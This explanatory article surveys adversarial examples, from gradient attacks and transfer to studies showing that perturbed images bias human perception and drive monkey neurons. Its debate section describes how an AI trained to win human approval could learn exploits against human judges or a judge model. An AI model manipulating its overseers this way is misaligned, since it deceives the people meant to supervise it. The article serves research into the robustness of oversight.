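# Adversarial examples that fool human perception and judgment

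## How an input can be built to cause a wrong judgment

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a perceiver or a judge err. The term comes from machine learning. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way in 2013 to make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, by slightly altering the pixel values. The two images usually looked the same to a person. In the best-known demonstration, a network labelled a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

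Adversarial inputs can fool more than neural networks. Researchers had shown by 2004 that they could fool simple spam filters in a similar way, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count people among the possible victims, since camouflage and disguises already deceive human eyes. Some plans for supervising AI systems give the final decision to a human judge. Those plans are vulnerable if a machine can search for inputs that fool people as efficiently as it searches for inputs that fool networks.

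### What makes an example adversarial

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to try such images on human viewers, rejects two common readings of "adversarial", as "invisible to humans" and as "labelled differently by machines and humans". Either reading would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition. An image that changes what a person sees has changed visibly, and if a mistake meant a departure from the human answer, humans could never make one. The paper's counterexample to the second reading is the question of whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people guess in a hurry.

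The last requirement is that the input be designed to cause a mistake, which presupposes a standard of truth apart from the judge. That standard is easy to find for prime numbers but harder for pictures, because a doctored photograph of a cat is no longer a photograph of anything. Elsayed and colleagues treated the label people gave the original picture as correct, and assumed that their changes were too small to alter the correct label. For arguments, the standard is whether the conclusion is true, so showing that an argument fooled a judge requires knowing the answer from another source.

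Most of the research starts from an ordinary input and adds something to it, called the perturbation. But the definition does not require an original input, as Gilmer and colleagues stress. An attacker may also compose an input from scratch, perhaps with no constraint except that it should not look suspicious. A person who writes a misleading argument usually works this way.

### Searching for the mistake

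An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. To make it label a cat as a dog, an attacker has to get the dog score above the cat score. The attacker uses the gradient of a score, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker changes every value in the direction that raises the dog score relative to the cat score, computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats.

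With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. Some budgets cap the change to each pixel value. Others cap the total change over the whole image, so a few pixels may change a great deal if the rest hardly change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe what became a standard procedure, which takes a step along the signs of the gradient and, if the step exceeds the budget, returns to the nearest permitted image. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but nearly all were about equally damaging, so the attack's success does not seem to depend on where the search starts.

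The attacker also has to choose a goal. Given a picture of a cat, a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, such as "dog". An untargeted attack succeeds with any label except "cat". Targeted attacks are harder, and more worrying when the judge is a person, because an attacker who can choose the error can use it.

Gradients make the search fast but are not required. An optimizer, in the broad sense, is any process that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. It can be an algorithm, a trained model, or a magician who drops the versions of a trick that audiences see through.

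### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for why changes too small to notice can produce a wrong answer. A very simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a fixed weight, add up the products, and answer "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 values. In this example, the values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and each value can change by up to 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

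The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.00008 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

Now let a coin toss decide each sign instead. Most of the contributions cancel, and if all the weights have the same size the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

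With the same budget, the aligned changes move the score nearly 390 times as far as the random ones. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, an image that starts at −5 has a 0.7% probability of being a dog. The aligned perturbation raises that probability to 99.9%, while the random one leaves it at 0.7%. A judge can therefore handle noise very well and still be fooled by changes found through a search. The number of pixels also matters, because the aligned total grows in proportion to that number and the random total only with its square root, provided that the weights do not shrink as pixels are added.

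Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is large, but people can still read the altered digits.

It is less clear how far this explanation holds for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are nearly linear and so share the weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this assumption failed a direct test. Along the path from a normal image to its adversarial version, the networks were less linear than in random directions. The arithmetic therefore explains how a large number of small, aligned changes can overwhelm a system that adds up evidence, but it is not a full account of any real network, let alone a person.

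### Attacks from outside

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can look inside the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the target's answers. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so people are black boxes in this sense.

Attackers usually get round this obstacle by searching for an adversarial example against a guide model, which is a stand-in for the system or person they want to influence. An attacker who can query the target can use the replies to train a copy, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) calls a "substitute". An attacker who cannot query the target can still train a model on similar data. In either case, the attacker hopes for transfer, which means that the example also works against a system that played no part in building it.

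Untargeted adversarial examples often transfer to other networks, but for a while targeted ones very rarely did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly. When they built untargeted examples against one network, the other four classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. When they aimed for a chosen wrong label, the other networks gave that label for at most 4% of the images. They then built each targeted example against four networks at once, and the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they had held back. These images had somewhat larger perturbations, but enlarging the perturbation had not helped when the examples were built against a single network, so size alone probably does not explain the gain.

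An image tuned on a single network can rely on quirks that no other network has, but an image that misleads four networks has to rely on something they share, and a fifth may share it too. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that transfer was associated with two properties of the perturbed image. The image lay close to the best attack on each of the guide models, and it lay in a flat region, where small changes to the image barely changed the attack's effect. An attack whose effect drops sharply with small changes is likely to fail on a target that differs slightly from its guides. Experiments are needed to show whether a human viewer shares enough with a set of networks for the method to work.

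Developers can use the same search to defend a network. In adversarial training, they keep generating adversarial examples against the network as it trains and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a game in which the attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the error and the developer picks the weights that minimise that maximum. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut one type of digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate close to 90%, as expected from the coin-toss calculation.

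Adversarial training protects only against perturbations within the budget the developer had in mind, and even that protection can be weak. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs classified 46% correctly under their strongest attacks. NIST adds that adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke. A judge that withstands every known attack may therefore still be unsafe to rely on.

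### Three things that can happen to a judge

Claims that an input "fools people" conflate three effects that differ greatly in importance. The input may make the judge less reliable, as fog does, so that errors increase in no particular direction. It may bias the judge toward an answer the attacker has chosen. Or it may cause a judge who would have answered correctly to answer wrongly.

A perturbation that biases people toward a particular answer is easy to confuse with one that only makes the picture harder to see. Suppose that 100 people glimpse a picture of a cat and must answer "cat" or "dog", and that 90 of them get it right. After a perturbation toward "dog", only 80 do. Bias could explain the drop, but so could a picture that is harder to see, because with two options everyone who misses the cat must answer "dog". One way to separate the two effects is to perturb a picture of an aeroplane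 toward "dog" and still require "cat" or "dog". Psychologists call this a forced choice, meaning that the participant must pick one of the answers offered even if none fits. If the perturbation only makes the picture harder to see, the answers should split evenly, so a split of 60 to 40 toward the attacker's choice would be evidence of bias. Elsayed and colleagues included a test of this kind, and another in which they turned the perturbation upside down to see whether visual clutter alone caused the errors.

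A clear bias in a forced choice is weaker than a changed judgment. A person who leans toward "dog" when looking at an aeroplane would say "aeroplane" if that were an option. But small biases can matter when a system is trained to win over judges. Shifting their choices by a few percentage points increases its reward, and over many thousands of rounds, training can find that bias and build on it.

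### Debate before a human judge

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. In the version described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and training rewards each system only for winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know much about travel, because each system has a reason to point out problems with the other's answer. In the paper's mathematical analogy, where the judge is a fast but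 limited algorithm and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Checking a single unopposed answer reaches only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

With people as judges, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call central and treat as an empirical question. Their small experiment gives some support to both sides. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. But the search for winning moves also found lies that worked, and these clustered on particular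 digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this, apparently by accident. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

A weakness of this kind allows an exploit, a feature of an input that changes a judge's verdict without bearing on whether the verdict is true. Gilmer and colleagues see adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In debate, the target is a human judge's approval, and Irving and colleagues concede that training a very capable system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and may miss a flaw in reasoning full of unfamiliar terms. Because human time is expensive, the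 proposal would also have a model trained to predict human verdicts judge most of the debates. That model would serve as a guide model, and exploits the debaters learned against it might or might not transfer to people.

The main safeguard in debate is the opponent, who can win by exposing any attempt at manipulation. This works only if the opponent can identify and explain the trick, and if the explanation stops the trick from working on the judge. One known way it fails is when a long false argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate in practice. Designers can prepare for failures they know about, but a capable optimizer rewarded only for winning might find exploits in arguments that neither the judges nor the designers had foreseen.

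## Images tuned on neural networks and shown to hurried viewers

Researchers can build adversarial images to fool a set of neural networks and then check whether people make the same mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues did this in 2018 with ten image classifiers. They placed a simulated retina in front of each network, a layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, because human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze. Without this layer, the changes to the images might have relied on detail too fine for people to see.

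The pictures came in three groups, each with two possible answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would make the networks give the wrong answer of the pair. It could change each pixel value by at most 32 levels, about an eighth of the full brightness range, which is enough for a viewer to notice. They kept a picture for the main test only if it fooled all ten networks. They then tried the attacks on two networks not used in the search, one of them adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the type of picture.

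The 38 human participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. They then pressed one of two buttons. People with more time to look almost never confuse a cat with a dog, so a small effect would not have shown up without the brief exposure. A brief glimpse also leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections, through which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. The networks used to tune the images had no such connections, so hurried viewers were a closer match for them.

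### Separating bias from damage

Elsayed and colleagues showed people clean pictures, adversarial pictures, and versions with the perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount of noise, its contrast and its texture the same, but the details no longer line up with the animal underneath. The flipped perturbation had almost no effect on the two test networks, which switched to the wrong answer on at most 1.5% of those pictures. If people do worse with the perturbation upright than upside down, the amount of noise cannot be the reason.

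Such a result could still occur if the perturbation hid features that viewers need to recognise the object. A perturbation tailored to a particular cat image might obscure the cat's ears, while the flipped copy obscures a patch of carpet. The aeroplane test described earlier, in which both offered answers are wrong, rules this out because the image contains no cat features to obscure. Elsayed and colleagues call this the "false" condition and used a slightly larger budget of 40 levels for it.

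In all three groups of pictures, participants picked the answer favoured by the perturbation significantly more than half the time. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables. Participants answered fastest for spiders and snakes and slowest for vegetables. Three groups are too few to establish that a stronger bias goes with faster answers, but within the groups, too, the bias was significant among quick answers and not among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster because an effective perturbation made them more confident. Another possibility is that people who took longer partly corrected a first impression.

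When the right answer was among the choices, participants also made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on these pictures than on each of the two comparison versions.

| Group | Participants | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
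| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About a third of the participants did no worse with the perturbation upright than with it flipped. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes, the group with the strongest bias in the false condition. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes the same data and reports that the upright perturbation increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped version. The same perturbations had fooled the ten guide networks every time.

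### What more time changes

Brief viewing may have contributed much to the errors. Four of the six participants who glimpsed an adversarial picture of a spider called it a snake. When Elsayed and colleagues later emailed the picture to 13 people, who could look at it for as long as they liked, none of them called it a snake. In slides from September 2018, the researchers concluded that transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. An email survey about one striking picture is thin evidence for that, though they also judged that most of their images would not mislead anyone who had time to look.

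They offered two explanations, which differ in how reliable they imply a careful human judge would be. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust, in which case taking one's time is a real defence. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may remain highly vulnerable, but to different images, which a search against networks without feedback does not find. Taking one's time would then defend only against images tuned on the wrong kind of network. The 2018 experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

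The effect did not vanish completely when viewers had more time. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 0.135 on the adversarial pictures and 0.089 on the flipped ones. This gap of 4.6 points is near the lower end of the range for hurried viewers, but the comparison is loose because the participants were different and saw only pets. The gap is also hard to interpret because, at 32 levels, an upright perturbation may hide more of the features that distinguish a cat from a dog than a flipped one does. People who cannot tell must still choose one of the two, so some of the extra errors may be guesses. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may also account for some of the original effect, so they needed another way to look for bias in unhurried viewers.

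### Two copies of one picture

Their solution was to display two altered copies of the same picture side by side and ask which looked more like a cat, for example, rather than what the picture showed. The copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Anything obvious in the original appeared in both copies, so it gave no reason to prefer either. The perturbations were also much smaller, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They were optimized against six networks while the picture was randomly rotated, resized and shifted, so that they would still work across different screens and viewing angles.

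In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered copies of a picture that already belonged to the class being tested. For a picture of a cat, one copy was perturbed to make the networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other to make them less confident. Any effect on people's choices might have come just from the first perturbation sharpening the cat or the second blurring it.

A second experiment, with 396 people, dealt with that by adding a perturbation toward some other class to one copy of a picture and the same perturbation, reversed left to right, to the other copy. The noise therefore had the same strength and texture in both copies, but it could still be more visible in one. People asked which of two pictures looks more like a cat, when neither shows one, might pick the more distorted picture. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this separately and found that the adversarial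 copies did look more distorted, but that distortion did not explain the choices.

The tightest control was an experiment in which another 389 people saw pairs of images, such as two copies of an omelette picture, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". They had to pick the more catlike image in some blocks of trials and the more trucklike one in others. Someone who always chose the sharper or the noisier copy would give the same answer to both questions, and so would follow the perturbation half the time. However, it is unclear what makes an omelette catlike, so participants may have understood the question in different ways.

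In all three experiments, people favoured the copy that the networks favoured. Across all budgets, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with the budget but was already detectable at 2 levels. At that budget, people followed the perturbation in the omelette-style pairs on about 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not guided the search. Some of this gap must come from inattentive people choosing at random, but Veerabadran and colleagues regard this as a minor factor.

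Each participant made 96 choices, not counting attention checks, so if the four budgets had equal shares, 24 were at 2 levels. Guessing would agree with the perturbation on 12 of those 24, and a rate of 52% gives about 12.5. Nobody could notice such a bias in their own answers, and the researchers could detect it only by pooling more than 9,000 choices. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People also made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single adversarial pictures, even at 16 levels.

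### Guessing what the machine answered

At the larger budgets, some participants may have noticed marks that looked a little like fur and worked out which copy the question was about. They would then have been making a deduction about the picture, not misperceiving it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had already shown that people can make such deductions. Much of their work used "fooling images", abstract patterns that an optimizer had built from scratch until a network confidently labelled them as familiar objects. The patterns' creators had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had named each pattern and asked them to guess the name.

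Participants choosing between the machine's label and a random one from the same set picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. That share was 90% when the instructions just asked what the picture was, without mentioning a machine. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, which also covered altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects, and concluded that human intuition predicts machine errors better than researchers had assumed.

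These participants were not fooled, and Zhou and Firestone do not claim that they were. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier must pick whichever label fits best. Likewise, a person in the side-by-side experiments who finds one omelette slightly more catlike has not mistaken it for a cat. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. The later result at 2 levels suggests that an image can bias a forced choice even when the viewer doesn't see the chosen object in it, although the panda perturbation was even smaller.

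Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the percentages of participants were a misleading measure of how much people and networks agreed. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test by guessing. They preferred to measure the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed, which was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

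Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal, which published his comments. He compared the dispute to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if the average loss is small. He and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the patterns were totally unrecognizable, and he is right that an average agreement of 10% also refutes it. But the average is the better guide to how far an optimizer can shift a person's judgment, because that question is about the size of the effect.

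Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments, which suggest that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. A network had labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. People can often pick that label out from random ones, but they find it much harder when the alternatives are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. For ten such patterns with four labels each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were competing labels. Guessing would give 25%. The network had picked its label from a thousand options with more than 99% confidence. Agreement also depended on the pattern. For example, when the researchers replaced the pattern that people found most like a penguin with the one they found least like a penguin, agreement fell from well above chance to below it.

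People did no better than chance at choosing the label a digit-reading network gave to patterns evolved pixel by pixel against it. They also performed at chance on static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made with a standard gradient search against two networks trained on photographs. The journal's reviewers objected that human failure means little if other networks fail on the same images. The published paper meets this objection with an experiment on 20 images, picked from 10,000 evolved ones, that at least nine of ten networks put in the same class. People still did well when the alternative labels were random, but with competing labels they chose the networks' label slightly less often than guessing would predict.

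This result is evidence against the idea that an image which misleads many networks will also mislead people. It does not contradict the experiments with perturbed photographs, because the methods differed. Dujmović and colleagues selected their images after they had been made, whereas Elsayed and colleagues searched for perturbations against all ten networks at once, and those perturbations could build on the real edges and textures in a photograph. The studies also measured different things. A pattern may make a person slightly more inclined to say "volcano" even if they still prefer "table lamp", and a test that records only the preferred label would miss this. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 effect is real, but stress that it lowered people's accuracy by less than ten points, while networks confidently misclassified the same pictures.

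### How much a two-point bias matters

In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the 2018 and 2023 studies, describes the effect at 2 levels as a bias of 2% to 3%. He takes it as a reason to worry more about AI systems that manipulate particular people. The experiments support part of this concern. They show that an attacker can choose an answer and, using only machines, find an image that nudges strangers toward it without their knowing why. Before 2018, it was reasonable to think that such perturbations had no effect on people.

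The nudge worked in forced choices where people had no better basis for choosing. When the answer was clear from the picture and people had time to look, they usually chose it, so the 52% rate is very weak evidence of how often an attacker could overturn a judgment. The researchers did not try to change beliefs that people cared about in any of the experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues mention that a politician's photograph might be made to look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

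Small biases matter more when many people decide together. If 11 people each lean 52% toward the attacker's answer and vote independently, the majority picks it about 55% of the time. With 1,001 people, the figure is about 90%. Adding judges, a standard way to cancel out individual mistakes, amplifies a mistake they all tend to make. The calculation holds only when the voters have no real evidence, because even modest evidence would outweigh a two-point lean.

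A search might also achieve more than 52%. The optimizer in these studies received no human responses, and more of the effect might carry over to people with a better guide model. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of the picture directly. They asked 396 people which of two copies looked more like the target class, and people chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges in the original picture, so people may have just liked the clearer structure. This experiment could not rule that out because it did not switch the question as the omelette one did. A separate test of the two guides found no significant difference in bias.

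Images tuned on adversarially trained networks have since produced much larger effects on people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which a lecture audience, given a few labels to choose from, agreed with the attacker's label at a perturbation budget of only 8 levels. Even these networks match human judgments imperfectly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) tested 17 adversarially robust networks on images designed to make other networks disagree. The networks gave the same answer as a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

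## Small image changes that alter what people see at normal viewing times

Adversarially trained networks have proved much better guides to human vision than ordinary ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared the two kinds by running the same search against four versions of one network design, ResNet-50. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10, in a unit explained below. The search used no human responses. For each photograph, it produced one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each wrong category.

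The 119 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes rest on one spot in everyday viewing. A blank grey screen followed, with no masking pattern. Participants then took as long as they liked to pick one of nine names: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. A few trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. Gaziv and colleagues used mistakes on those trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

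### Losing the original answer and gaining a chosen one

At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

The 90% figure doesn't show on its own that people saw a different animal. Someone guessing among nine names would miss the original category 89% of the time, so a perturbation could produce this result just by making the animal unrecognisable. The targeted perturbations rule that out as a general explanation. At the same budget, people named the category the attacker had chosen about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

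Gaziv and colleagues also tried a cruder method, blending each photograph with real photographs from the target category as far as the limit on image changes allowed. People named the target no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. The search must therefore have found changes that influence perception more than a faint overlay of the target does.

The method did not depend on the particular photographs. People named the chosen category 51% of the time with pictures of the same animals from other sources, and 55% of the time with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The amount of adversarial training mattered more. Of the three adversarially trained versions, the one trained at a budget of 1 matched human answers less well, and the one trained at a budget of 10 disrupted human answers less for a given size of perturbation. Even the best version was more fragile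 than people. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second network trained in the same way.

Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption. The 2018 experiment left open whether people who take their time are robust or are merely vulnerable to different images. This result favours the second explanation, because perturbations guided by ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, still worked on people who had looked for 800 milliseconds, long enough for feedback in the brain to act. The result does not extend to someone who studies a picture for a minute, which the experiment did not allow.

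### What a budget of 30 allows

The budget limits the total size of the perturbation. To compute it, one squares the change to every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The images had 150,528 values running from 0 to 1, so a total of 30 corresponds to a typical change (the root mean square) of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 of the usual 255 brightness levels. In the 2018 experiment, the cap was 32 levels for every value. The later perturbations were therefore probably no larger overall, although a search that altered only a tenth of the values could move each of them by about 62 levels.

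The change is also modest by other measures. Two photographs from the collection that Gaziv and colleagues used are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is less than a quarter of that distance. The team chose this budget because random noise of up to roughly that size barely affects people's ability to recognise objects.

The larger effect since 2018 probably comes from a better guide model rather than a larger image change, but Elsayed and colleagues also offered two answers instead of nine, showed each picture for a third as long, and followed it with a mask. The comparison within the 2023 experiment is cleaner because Gaziv and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained guides on the same photographs, with the same budgets and task. It still puts ordinary networks at a slight disadvantage, because each search used only one of them, whereas the earlier searches used six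 or ten together, which helps perturbations transfer.

### Fooled, or looking at a different picture?

When people call an altered photograph of a dog a frog, they may be mistaken, or the changes may have turned it into a picture of a frog. For example, if an artist adds a few lines that turn a drawing of a duck into a rabbit, people who then call it a rabbit are not mistaken.

Some of the results from 2023 fit this second reading. Gaziv and colleagues also started the search from random noise, and people named the chosen category 70% of the time, more often than when the search started from a photograph. Noise contains no animal to misidentify, so people who answer "dog" are either describing what the search produced or guessing what it was meant to produce. Guessing is possible because the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. In another test, Gaziv and colleagues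 targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird. Many of the resulting pictures combined recognisable features of both animals rather than simply placing them side by side.

The argument for calling the viewer's answer a mistake is based on the picture's origin. The camera pointed at a dog, most of the original image remains, and random noise of the same size would not have changed people's answers. A viewer who takes the altered picture as evidence of what was in front of the camera will form a false belief. But the 2018 study's assumption that the original label stays correct becomes harder to defend as attacks improve, because if most people see a frog without being rushed, "dog" is correct only as a description of what was originally photographed.

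Participants chose the name that best described the image, so someone who saw a convincing frog and someone who saw a dog with strange froglike markings could both have pressed "frog". To tell these cases apart, researchers could give people unlimited time and ask what the original photograph had shown, or whether anyone had altered it. If viewers could still identify the dog, the alteration would have changed which label they chose without hiding the original animal. If they could not, the image would in practice be a picture of a frog, even though it began as a photograph of a dog.

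On either reading, the attacker got strangers to give a particular answer by changing the image slightly. But people who report a real change in a picture are seeing it correctly, and the change counts as an exploit only if it causes a mistake. The 2023 results show that people are much more sensitive to certain small changes than researchers had assumed. They are weaker evidence that human perception has exploits, because many of the changes may have altered what the picture depicts.

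### Why the ordinary guide fails

A network can classify photographs well by relying on any pattern that goes with the right label, including fine texture. Fur is a real sign of a cat, so giving it a lot of weight works on ordinary photographs. But an attacker can add a trace of furlike texture that strongly affects the network's answer and barely affects a person's. Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on patterns that a small change can fake. To change the trained network's answer, an attacker then has to alter larger shapes and contours, which people also use.

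Recordings from monkeys support this account. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, placed electrodes in face-sensitive areas of two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. They fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to the responses at each recording site. The two networks did about equally well on the usual test, predicting responses to new natural photographs.

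Prince and colleagues then used each network to control the responses. For each of the five most reliable sites, they took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, which the network predicted would lower or raise the firing rate in regular steps. The correlation between the intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second with the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the ordinary network. The ordinary network's images appeared to rely on local texture such as hair and fur, and the adversarially trained network's on the outline of the face. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, also reports good control from an adversarially trained network of a different design, a vision transformer.

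*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a later abstract from the same line of work, reports that some networks that cannot produce images that drive a neuron can still predict which images from other networks will drive it. A search of this kind needs both a source of candidate images and a way to score them, and a model that fails at the first may be adequate for the second. So even if searches against one model fail, an attacker who gets candidates elsewhere might still be able to use that model to score them.

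Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how precise this control can become in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. On the first day, they measured responses to more than 10,000 images, and overnight they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses. They searched for image perturbations that would raise the activity of one chosen site, or a chosen combination of sites, without changing the activity of the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed images.

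One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the unaltered pictures and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Over four experiments with chosen combinations of sites, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended ones, though smaller than the model had predicted. The perturbations had to be tailored to the picture. When the researchers used the model to search for one fixed perturbation that would work on any picture, the predicted effect averaged out to zero.

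The perturbations were nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who did not test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same conscious image. If so, a perturbation could greatly change neural activity without altering what anyone sees. They speculate that it might still influence later brain areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but nobody has shown that this happens. Such an effect would be closer to an exploit than making a dog look like a frog, because the viewer would have no visible change to report or discount.

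### Strong transfer with poor agreement

Reznik and colleagues tested whether a network that can find images that change what people see also sees roughly as people do. They took four adversarially trained networks and, for each pair, searched for images that one network confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and the other confidently gave a second, such as "container ship". They produced the candidates with a separate network that generates photograph-like images, so that the results would contain recognisable objects instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 images.

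Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it. The majority choice of the other participants matched those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. The networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% even when all ten people agreed or when they said they were certain.

The 50% average across the networks follows largely from the design, because each answer had to match exactly one of the two networks. The result is still informative because none of the four did better at the expense of the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that had captured the average person's preferences would have matched people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. When they tested each of the four on images built to divide the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, so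 much of the mismatch was specific to the network under attack.

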